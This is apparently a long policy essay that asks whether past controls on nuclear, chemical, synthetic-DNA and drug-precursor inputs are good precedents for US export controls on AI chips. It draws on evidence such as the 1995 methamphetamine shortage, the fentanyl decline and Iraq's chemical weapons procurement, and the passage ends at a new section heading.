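# Controls on nuclear, chemical and biological inputs as precedents for governing AI chips

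## The three regimes, the AI chip supply chain and the argument from precedent

Governments sometimes control a dangerous technology by controlling an input its users must get from someone else. A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, a maker of nerve agent needs particular chemicals, and a laboratory that wants to build a virus from its published genome needs synthetic DNA. Rules have grown up around the suppliers of each of these inputs, including export licenses, plant inspections and checks on customers. Since 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the advanced chips on which developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some writers on AI policy cite the older regimes as evidence that such controls can work and keep working, while others think the comparison is misleading.

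Three terms recur in the dispute. An upstream chokepoint is an input needed for many later uses and made by so few suppliers that controlling them amounts to controlling access to it. Downstream use is whatever buyers then do with the input, such as running a reactor, making a pesticide, building a gene, or training or running an AI model. An input is dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes synthetic DNA as both fundamental to American biotechnology and open to accidental or deliberate misuse. Uranium, many weapon precursors and AI chips are also dual-use, which is why governments ration and supervise them even though a ban would be simpler.

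### Four supply chains

Mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share, nowadays in long cascades of centrifuges. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched and goes mainly into reactor fuel. At 20% or more it counts as highly enriched, though bomb designers want a much higher share. Bombs can also be made from plutonium, which is extracted from spent reactor fuel by reprocessing. Controls cover the whole chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists national and international tracking of mines, yellowcake, enrichment plants and enriched uranium, together with export controls, remote monitoring, serial numbers and inspections by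 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The controls concentrate on enrichment because enrichment capacity largely determines a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

Chemical weapons start from bulk industrial chemicals. Chemists convert these into precursors, the compounds from which an agent is made, and then convert the precursors into the agent. Precursors are difficult to control because they can also have ordinary commercial uses. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas and also a solvent for inks and dyes. The exporting states of the Australia Group, an informal club that began meeting in 1985, license exports of listed precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates the production, use and stockpiling of listed chemicals, and inspectors from the convention's organization in The Hague visit the facilities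 that make them.

The DNA supply chain begins when a researcher sends a text file containing a sequence of bases to a company, which synthesizes the molecule and ships it. The laboratory can then join such pieces into genes or even the whole genome of a bacterium or virus. The control applies when the company receives the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, describes how providers compare each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins and, if they find a match, investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these companies the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. A benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, moves that checkpoint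 from the order for DNA to the sale of the machine.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, calls DNA synthesis an upstream chokepoint. Its position in the supply chain makes it one, since nearly everyone who wants a long custom sequence has to go through it. But it is much less of a chokepoint by number of suppliers. The post's goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of the companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop devices should screen both orders and customers, which is a goal for an industry of many firms.

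The chip chain is narrow in both respects. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory, while three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. Developers train a model on thousands of these chips, which they own or rent, in a data center. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone who has the file can copy.

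US controls began near the top of this chain and have moved down it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule covering both advanced chips and semiconductor manufacturing on October 7, 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS has also loosened some controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. In November 2026, BIS extended controls to data centers abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The same rule removed the export control on the weights of the most advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). US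 export controls now cover the machines, the chips and some uses of data centers, but not model weights, the last link in the chain.

### When the older controls arrived

None of the older regimes was in place before the technology had spread. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Robert McNamara, US defense secretary in the 1960s, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973 and that many others would follow as costs fell. The United States and the Soviet Union began serious negotiations in 1965 and had a treaty in 1968. By then, five states had tested a bomb.

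| Control | State of use at the time | Event or alarm behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states had tested nuclear weapons | Forecasts of many new nuclear states |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, mid-1970s | Suppliers were exporting reactors and fuel technology | India's nuclear test of 1974 |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Chemical firms in many countries traded precursors | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran |
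| US policy on DNA synthesis, November 2026 | Laboratories had long ordered DNA online, and benchtop machines were on sale | Fear that AI would make pathogens easier to build |

The DNA row fits the pattern least well. Firms had screened orders voluntarily for years before the government required federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers, a change that 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing the journal *Science*. No synthetic-DNA attack prompted the requirement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists biosecurity incidents among the sources of political momentum, though along with bipartisan concern for national security and the industry's own wish for binding rules.

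Governments came late to controlling nuclear and chemical technology and still found an input worth controlling, which counts against the view that controls are futile once a technology is in wide use. The chronology also suggests that the political will came from shocks. Sastry and colleagues, following an earlier critic of the nuclear analogy, describe nuclear governance as evolving over decades, through crises, into a patchwork. No comparable event prompted the first AI chip controls, which came some weeks before the release of ChatGPT. One government imposed them, whereas the nuclear and chemical rows of the table list agreements among many.

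### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument from precedent is short. "Compute" here means computing power, and the chips that supply it.

1. To build the dangerous capability, a developer needs the input.
2. Few suppliers can make the input, and newcomers cannot soon join them.
3. Authorities can count the input and withhold it from particular buyers.
4. Controls on other inputs with these features have lasted for decades, even after use of the technology had spread.
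5. Controls on compute can therefore last too.

Evidence about chips can settle the claims about need, scarcity and countability, but the historical claim supports the conclusion only if chips share the features of the older inputs that made controls on them last. A critic can accept that uranium controls have held up for half a century and that TSMC has no rival, and still reject the conclusion by naming a relevant feature that uranium has and chips lack. Most of the serious disagreement takes this form.

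Sastry and colleagues published an early, full version of the argument in February 2024. They attribute four properties to compute. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, its supply chain is very concentrated. Data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI, have most of these properties to a lesser degree, mainly because people can copy them at almost no cost.

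An appendix to the paper compares making AI models with enriching uranium. Miners and enrichment plants turn ore into yellowcake and yellowcake into enriched uranium; chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to turn data into a model. Each process is long, expensive and open to monitoring. A footnote adds that chips do the processing rather than being processed, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data center more like an enrichment plant. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a centrifuge keeps working, so past success in controlling uranium fuel does not by itself show that controls on durable machines would succeed.

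The same appendix says that compute may even have an advantage over nuclear goods, because some steps in the chip chain have only one manufacturer, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a non-proliferation treaty for AI, repeats the figures and concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because it sets the narrowest links of the chip chain against a whole list that includes many auxiliary industrial goods. It also counts manufacturers at one moment, which shows little about how soon another could start. *How to Catch a GPU* is firmer about new manufacturers. It assessed in 2026 that nobody can build a covert plant for frontier AI chips, because the plant would have to be too large and complex.

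Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear analogy fails in places. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they detect nuclear material, and much of nuclear inspection depends on matching radioactive emissions to the chemistry of uranium and plutonium. A more serious problem is that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of model weights. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one, but a moderately skilled person with a model's weights can skip the compute-intensive training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that chips are not radioactive, but it accepts that the structural parallels are genuine. It reports a view in the literature that the chemical weapons regime, with its focus on precursors, is also a strong analogy.

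The paper's conclusion is also weaker than step 5. It partly credits the nuclear regime for the low rate of proliferation and the absence of nuclear terrorism, and calls the regime a proof of concept for governing a sought-after dual-use technology worldwide. But it expects progress in hardware and algorithms to weaken compute controls over time, and suggests that such controls may determine when various actors gain a capability more than whether they do. Citing the paper as evidence that chip controls can last as nuclear controls have therefore overstates its conclusion.

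### Supporters and critics

Later proposals put more weight on the precedent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a "Superintelligence Strategy" in 2025 with three parts: deterrence between great powers, competitiveness for the United States, and non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala, summarizes the non-proliferation measures as securing compute, protecting model weights and putting up technical barriers to misuse. The strategy relies on the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure to deter rival great powers, modeled on mutual assured destruction. The chip controls therefore have to stop only smugglers and terrorists, which is much easier than stopping a state that can pay for its own chip industry.

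*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with a draft treaty based on monitoring chip production and sales. It also considers banning states outside the agreement from renting chips in member countries. If monitoring production and stopping smugglers proved infeasible, the alternative would be a ban on making any new AI chips. Such a treaty has to work against major states for as long as the danger persists, so it depends on the strongest form of the historical premise.

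Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations reject the nuclear precedent most directly, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and denies it to others that want weapons. A cartel works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Kahn and Horowitz argue that plutonium and enriched uranium meet that test and that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips to China, Chinese firms may in time match the leading firms, the skill to make slightly older chips is already spreading, and better algorithms reduce the need for top chips.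 States will also have less reason to stockpile controlled chips if freely available models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

They also cite two other differences. AI is a general-purpose technology with far more uses than nuclear fission, and its strategic value increases gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon immediately changes a state's position.

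The claim about excludability rests partly on a contrast that the nuclear case does not quite support. Kahn and Horowitz write of finite and geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore occurs in many countries. The scarce input has been the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. This is a scarcity of industrial capacity, as with ASML and TSMC, and states have overcome it before. Smuggling does not prove that chips cannot be controlled either. Sastry and colleagues point out that North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal networks, yet no one concluded from this that uranium is not excludable. Kahn and Horowitz cite reports of chip smuggling but do not estimate what share of the supply leaks. Their point about sufficiency is stronger. If a model one step behind the frontier can do the harm in question, frontier chips are not needed, however few firms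 make them. The two sides disagree less about duration than their titles suggest, since Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls provide a period before competitors catch up, which is close to what Sastry and colleagues expect.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject the analogy but accept the part most relevant here, that nuclear explosions and large language models both depend on finite physical inputs that few actors can supply. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of compute. They object that peaceful and harmful uses can be separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those activities, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that depend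 on this distinction. An AI system that helps a chemist find a drug, however, may help someone else make a neurotoxin. The objection does not change the fact that chips are scarce, but it bears on how a supplier could tell a good customer from a bad one.

Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about AI, selected from searches of two citation databases, a preprint server and the web. The works fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Their authors usually justify comparing AI with nuclear technology by citing dual use, strategic importance and the scale of possible harm. They also list differences, including the intangibility of software, the speed of progress, the leading role of private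 firms and the lack of a shared alarm like the one after Hiroshima.

Her central finding is that much of this work does not depend on the two fields being closely alike. Authors borrow concepts such as deterrence, or take warnings from failures, most often the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. They also cite that period to show that radical proposals can get a serious hearing. Where the reviewed works discuss chips, she finds that they adapt the logic of input control but do not adopt the specific methods of nuclear inspection.

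This is a fair defense of the analogy as a tool for thought, but it does little to support the argument from precedent. Inferring that compute controls can last because uranium controls have lasted means claiming that the two are alike in the relevant respects, and the looser uses of the analogy that Hatz defends do not require that claim. Her selection rule also probably removed some critics, because it excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI. The count of 43 measures interest in the nuclear precedent and is not evidence that the controls would transfer.

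### Ten conditions

The inference reaches AI chips only so far as chips share the features that let the older controls endure. The three regimes and the quarrels over compute suggest ten such conditions:

1. Nobody can reach the same capability with a different or uncontrolled input.
2. Excluded states cannot make the input themselves for as long as the control has to work.
3. Buyers use the input up and have to come back for more, so that a refusal soon hurts.
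4. Legitimate demand is small enough, or distinctive enough, for officials to pick out a harmful purchase.
5. Nature fixes the point at which the input becomes dangerous, and the legal threshold can stay put.
6. Suppliers cannot profitably sell a product just under the threshold that does nearly the same job.
7. Every supplier applies the control, because a refused buyer needs only one that does not.
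8. After the sale, authorities can still find out where the input is and who is using it.
9. The capability cannot cross a border without the goods, whether through rented computing power or through the transfer of designs, software or model weights.
10. Excluded states gain enough by accepting the control to prefer it to working around it.

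## What a supply control can achieve and how its success is judged

The argument from precedent relies on the claim that controls on other inputs have lasted for decades. This can mean that governments have kept the rules in force, which the dates of the treaties are enough to prove. It can also mean that the rules have continued to prevent people from doing something, which is much harder to establish and depends on what the control was meant to achieve.

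A supply control can have four results. It achieves denial if the buyer does not get the capability they want while the control is in force, and delay if they get it later than they otherwise would have. It imposes a burden if the buyer has to pay more, or make do with less of the input or a worse version of it. It achieves detection if the attempt to buy reveals the buyer to somebody who can act on the information.

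A control may achieve one of these results without the others. If smugglers deliver chips to an excluded developer at twice the list price, the control has raised the developer's costs without denying it the chips. Whether it also delays the developer's next model depends on how many chips arrive. A DNA company may detect and report a dangerous order, but the customer may then get the same sequence from a firm that does not screen. The value of each result also varies with the buyer. A tripled price may put a weapon out of reach of a small terrorist group, but a government that badly wants the weapon will pay. For chips, the draft treaty against superintelligence depends on denial, whereas Sastry and colleagues expect mostly delay. Evidence that a control had delayed a program by five years would therefore support their case but undermine the case for the treaty.

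Governments usually report what they can count, such as licenses refused or goods seized. These are outputs, which foreign policy officials find much easier to measure than outcomes, according to Prescott (2026), *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn’t*. A rule can also be in force and have no measurable effect. In 2005 the United States regulated mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin. A systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, found no change in heroin prices, purity or seizures, probably because heroin makers used the pure chemical, which an earlier law already covered. The reviewers add that the rule may have removed a fallback for producers who ran short of the pure chemical. That benefit would not appear in the data, so the lack of a measured effect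 does not prove that the rule was useless.

### The missing comparison for nuclear weapons

People usually cite the small number of nuclear-armed states as evidence that nuclear controls have worked. In the early 1960s, McNamara forecast that as many as eight more states could have nuclear weapons by 1973. Over the next decade, only China and Israel joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and Israel did so without announcing it. India, Pakistan and North Korea followed later, bringing the total to nine today, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor. South Africa also built a few bombs but later dismantled them.

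The gap between forecast and outcome does not measure the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The forecast is a poor estimate of that, since McNamara may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb, and officials often issue such warnings to prompt policies that will prevent what they predict. There are four competing explanations for the outcome, and each has a case that it doesn't easily explain.

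| Explanation | What it implies | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Supply controls | States that want a bomb get stuck, or slow down, at enrichment or reprocessing | Pakistan and North Korea built bombs after suppliers had tightened their rules |
| Security guarantees | Allies of a nuclear power abstain even when they have the means | Britain and France built bombs as members of NATO |
| Norms | States abstain even when they have the means and feel threatened | North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later left it |
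| Lack of interest | Most governments never start a program, whatever suppliers will sell | South Korea and Taiwan started programs and gave them up under US pressure |

Most states never tried to build a bomb, so their abstention is little evidence of whether supply controls work. If supply controls mattered, then among the states that did try, those that had to import enrichment or reprocessing technology should have failed more often, or taken longer, than those that could make it, and the difference should have grown after suppliers began to coordinate in the 1970s. Japan enriches uranium and separates plutonium, so a shortage of technology cannot explain why it has no bomb. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues that many states could have built simple centrifuges unaided. If he is right, export controls explain even less of why most states have no bomb.

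Even a careful comparison of states that were refused supplies with states that received them can misjudge the effect of controls. Suppliers refuse the states they suspect, so the refused group contains the most determined seekers, which makes the controls look weaker than they are. By raising costs, controls may also deter some governments from ever starting a program, and those governments then appear uninterested. Controls can also look stronger than they are, because the governments that restrict supply often provide security guarantees too. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the United States pressed for the sale to be canceled and let Seoul know that the alliance was at stake. Attributing South Korea's lack of nuclear weapons to the canceled sale alone would overstate what supply control achieved. There have been only a few dozen serious candidates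 for nuclear weapons in eighty years, so statistical methods can do little to separate the causes.

Expert judgment has to fill the gap. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton (2016) judged the regime for managing such technology "remarkably successful to date" but increasingly stressed, with bleak prospects for strengthening it. Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, illustrates the stress with laser enrichment. An American enrichment company abandoned the US program in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, but in 2006 General Electric acquired the rights to an Australian laser process called Silex and began to commercialize it. General Electric's joint venture with Hitachi advertised a plant that would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton points out that these qualities might also make a secret plant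 harder to find. Laser enrichment therefore threatens detection as well as denial, since a technology that few states can master may still weaken inspection if those few can hide it.

He judges the whole regime, including safeguards and inspections as well as export controls, and does not estimate how many states would have built bombs without it. Neither he nor Sastry and colleagues, who give the regime partial credit, say how much of the outcome came from controlling the input.

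### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Researchers can come closer to isolating the effect of a supply control in drug markets, where a government sometimes cuts off an ingredient abruptly and hospitals, police and laboratories keep regular records before and after. In the best-known case, from the United States, methamphetamine makers used the medicine ephedrine as a precursor, and distributors of products containing ephedrine alone were exempt from federal record-keeping and reporting. The Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act ended the exemption and allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used in American methamphetamine.

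Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the sudden closure as a natural experiment, tracking California's methamphetamine market before and after it and comparing the changes with trends for other drugs. Hospital admissions involving heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, and arrests for heroin and cocaine did not fall. A general decline in drug use or a lull in policing is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in the methamphetamine market. The table combines their estimates with the recovery times that Giommoni and colleagues report from the same study.

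| Measure | Change after the interruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

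Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, although reducing crime is one of the usual reasons for suppressing a drug. For about a year and a half, the control made methamphetamine scarcer, weaker and for a time more expensive, and fewer people were harmed by it, but producers could still make the drug.

Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to the input's highly concentrated market, and they expected it to be hard to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources of supply, such as cocaine and heroin. This supports one premise of the argument for chip controls, because controlling an input with few suppliers gave the authorities leverage over a drug already in wide use. The recovery shows how quickly that leverage can disappear when producers can turn to other sources.

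### Other precursor controls

Later studies rank the 1995 episode among the larger successes. *A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations* (McKetin et al., 2011) found ten adequately designed studies, covering 13 regulations and two law-enforcement operations. Two of the largest effects followed the closure of rogue pharmaceutical companies. Regulations that had no effect usually failed because producers had other sources of the chemicals or dealers could import finished methamphetamine.

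Giommoni and colleagues extended the search to other drugs and countries. They found 26 studies covering 37 interventions, and classed 14 of the interventions as effective and 23 as ineffective. Both company closures were effective, compared with five of the ten controls on wholesale trade and seven of the 25 on retail sales. This fits the idea of an upstream chokepoint, because large producers do not buy their ingredients from pharmacies.

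These counts can't be used as success rates for a new control. The review lists the 1995 law and the 1995 closures as separate interventions, although they affected the same market in the same year. The studies it cites found nearly the same drop in purity for each, 68 percentage points across the continental United States for the law and 70 in California for the closures, so the review may be counting one shock twice. "Effective" also covers quite different results. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that state limits on retail sales reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no change in arrests, consumption or the price of the drug.

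Freylejer and Orr offer an explanation in a 2023 study that the review includes. They estimate that precursor controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imports from Mexico then replaced much of the domestic supply and offset 62% to 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. The controls raised American producers' costs as intended, but users could still buy the drug.

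How long the effects last also varies. Giommoni and colleagues put the usual range for methamphetamine at four months to two years, although in one case they review, a 1997 US regulation, hospital admissions were still below their earlier level eight years later. A 1989 law produced heroin shortages that lasted two to five years. A 2006 US rule on sodium permanganate, an oxidizer used in making cocaine, appears to have doubled the price of cocaine and cut the share of Americans who had used it in the past year by 32%, with little or no recovery over the five to eight years that researchers followed. The reviewers treat this result with caution and propose checking whether other countries that import South American cocaine had a similar shortage, as they should have if the rule was responsible. In 27% of the studies they reviewed, they see a high risk that some unrelated change affected the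 results.

None of the studies examines enforcement in depth, so the reviewers cannot tell whether a control works simply by making the chemical harder to obtain, or only when police and regulators pursue violators. The two company closures suggest that enforcement matters, but the 1995 closures coincided with a new law that made them easier, and the available data do not separate the effect of the closures from that of the law.

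Methamphetamine producers have also changed the chemicals they use. UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, reports that between 2014 and 2021 they relied increasingly on precursors related to the chemical P-2-P. As some of these came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024.

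### Fentanyl and China's precursor controls

No study of fentanyl met the review's criteria, but a more recent paper suggests a much larger success than the one in 1995. Annual US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had dropped by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., *Science*, 2026) argues that a major disruption of the trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", contributed to the fall. China is an important source of fentanyl precursors.

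Several indicators suggest that fentanyl became scarcer. The average purity of seized powder fell by more than half between early 2023 and the end of 2024, and seizures fell to 37% below their 2023 peak, according to El Financiero's *¿Trump termina con la ‘epidemia’ de fentanilo?* (2026). Reddit users began writing about a fentanyl "drought" in mid-2023. Deaths also began to fall in Canada at about the same time. Canada has different drug policies and makes more of its fentanyl domestically from imported precursors, so the parallel decline is evidence against explanations based on American policy alone.

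Prescott gives much of the credit to American diplomacy, which led to an agreement on precursors at the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. But purity and deaths had started to fall months earlier, which makes it harder to credit the agreement itself. American pressure earlier in the year may have contributed, or China may have acted for its own reasons.

Other researchers doubt that one shock explains the decline. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (2026) notes that death rates in some states peaked as early as 2021 and then fell gradually. It also notes that Vangelov and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* suggests that fewer people were at risk, partly because doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids. One model published in 2022, before any shortage,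 predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity does not mean lower supply, since dealers may be selling as many bags as before with less fentanyl in each. This objection matters less for claims about precursors than for claims about how easily users can buy drugs. The same number of weaker bags contains less fentanyl in total, which is what a precursor shortage would produce. Filter's doubts about the Reddit evidence are harder to answer, because people who post in a fentanyl forum are not a representative sample of users.

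Maryland Today's *Study* (2026) reports that the decline has lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers still have access to other chemicals and methods. Opioid deaths of all kinds fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, and *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* cites early, partial data that suggest a further fall in 2025. Either the shortage has lasted unusually long, or something besides precursor supply is also reducing deaths. The evidence for a precursor effect is weaker here than for 1995, when researchers knew which suppliers had closed and in which month.

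### From drug markets to weapons and chips

The precursor studies show that cutting off a concentrated input can reduce harm quickly. But they measure changes across large populations, where halving hospital admissions is a great gain even if thousands of people still obtain the drug. With nuclear or biological weapons, a single buyer who gets through may cause all the harm the control was meant to prevent. A fall in average supply is weak evidence that a control will stop that buyer, who may need only a tiny fraction of what a national drug market consumes. A developer trying to train a leading AI model is easier to stop in this respect, because it has to obtain thousands of chips.

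The recovery times also cannot be applied to chips. Methamphetamine producers could recover within 18 months because other suppliers and other chemicals were available, whereas a country cut off from advanced chips would have to build its own chip industry, which is far harder. But a large state has more money and patience than drug traffickers had, and it can subsidize that industry for as long as it takes. A cutoff would probably also take longer to show its first effects, because chips, unlike precursors, are not used up.

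Measuring the effect of controls would also be harder for chips. Dobkin and Nicosia had prices, purity tests and hospital records from a market with many sellers and users, but only a few developers train frontier models. If a rival keeps pace under export controls, it may have evaded them or got by with fewer chips and better algorithms. An evaluator cannot tell which from the gap between the rival's models and the leaders'.

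## Whether the controlled input can be replaced: chemical precursors in Iraq and Japan

The methamphetamine makers who lost two suppliers in 1995 found other sources, so those suppliers were useful to them but not indispensable. An input is indispensable if someone who cannot get it also cannot reach the harmful result by using a different input, using a different process, or making the input from materials one step back in the supply chain.

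Few inputs pass this test outright, so it is more useful to ask how much more a buyer would have to spend to do without the input. Suppose a buyer can reach the result at cost C with the controlled input and at cost D by the cheapest route still open, with lost time priced into both. Even a perfectly enforced control adds only D − C to the buyer's costs. D depends partly on what the buyer will accept, since a weapon that spoils in storage or a model slightly behind the best may be good enough.

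Nuclear weapons are the simplest case, because the controls cover both of the materials that bomb makers use. Chemical weapons are much harder to control, because several agents would serve the same military purpose and their precursors can themselves be made from other chemicals.

### Iraq's suppliers

Iraq's first attempts at chemical weapons, in the 1970s, produced little. After its war with Iran began in 1980, it launched an industrial program, although it could not make the precursors or the equipment to process them. The program used the name of a state pesticide enterprise, which was a convincing cover because pesticide plants used similar technology and raw materials, and Iraqi farmers needed pesticides. *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over inspections in Iraq, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers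 to the chemical, biological and missile programs between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 95% of the precursors came from abroad.

The Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (2004), who led the Iraq Survey Group's search for weapons after the US invasion, reported that West German companies supervised construction of the main complex near Samarra, using East German designs. One firm described what it had built as multi-purpose pilot plants. UNMOVIC found that only some suppliers knew the real purpose of their goods. No international control covered such exports at the time.

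In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons, and in April several governments began to require licenses for certain precursors, as the Australia Group's *Background Paper* recounts. The rules differed between countries, and the Australia Group's *History* reports that attempts to evade them soon became apparent. Fifteen countries therefore met in Brussels in June 1985 to align their licensing. That meeting was the start of the Australia Group, whose members later in the decade also required licenses for equipment used to make chemical and biological weapons. The group now has 42 member countries and the European Union, according to Australian foreign minister Wong's statement *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*.

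Iraq moved most of its precursor buying to companies in countries that had no controls or did not fully apply them. It used intermediaries and false papers where it had to, and stockpiled more than it needed at the time. It obtained over 1,000 tons of precursors through intermediaries, at a considerably higher price. Iraq had also come to see its dependence on foreign precursors as a weakness, and in 1985 it started planning three precursor plants of its own near Fallujah.

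The table sets Iraq's declared production, as UNMOVIC reports it, beside these events. It leaves out about four tons of the nerve agent VX.

| Year | Mustard (metric tons) | Tabun and sarin (metric tons) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 150 | 0 | No international controls |
| 1984 | 240 | 65 | First national licensing of precursors |
| 1985 | 350 | 100 | First meeting of the Australia Group; Iraq plans its own precursor plants |
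| 1986 | 350 | 120 | Work at Fallujah starts around this time |
| 1987 | 899 | 209 | Iraq buys through intermediaries and countries with weak controls |
| 1988 | 494 | 394 | War with Iran ends in August |

Iraq declared almost four times as much mustard for 1987 as for 1984. UN inspectors could not fully verify these figures because Iraq said it had destroyed the records. If they are roughly right, the controls did not deny Iraq chemical weapons. The controls also did not protect the people Iraq attacked. The Special Advisor to the DCI reports that Iraq used almost two-thirds of its chemical munitions in the last 18 months of the war.

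The controls may still have reduced production. UNMOVIC concludes that export licensing "significantly slowed down and limited" Iraq's procurement without stopping it. Iraq acknowledged shortages of precursors and equipment in the late 1980s, though it had a motive to make its program look smaller and more troubled than it was. Nobody knows how much mustard agent Iraq would have made in 1987 with free access to Western suppliers.

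Iraq also accepted nerve agents with impurities that shortened their shelf life. This mattered little during the war, because the army used the agent as fast as the plants could make it, but it became a serious problem once Iraq wanted a stockpile to deter its enemies. In the biological program, export controls stopped Iraq from buying fermentation equipment for a dedicated weapons plant. Iraq instead took equipment it already owned from civilian facilities and converted a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant to weapons work.

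### One step further back

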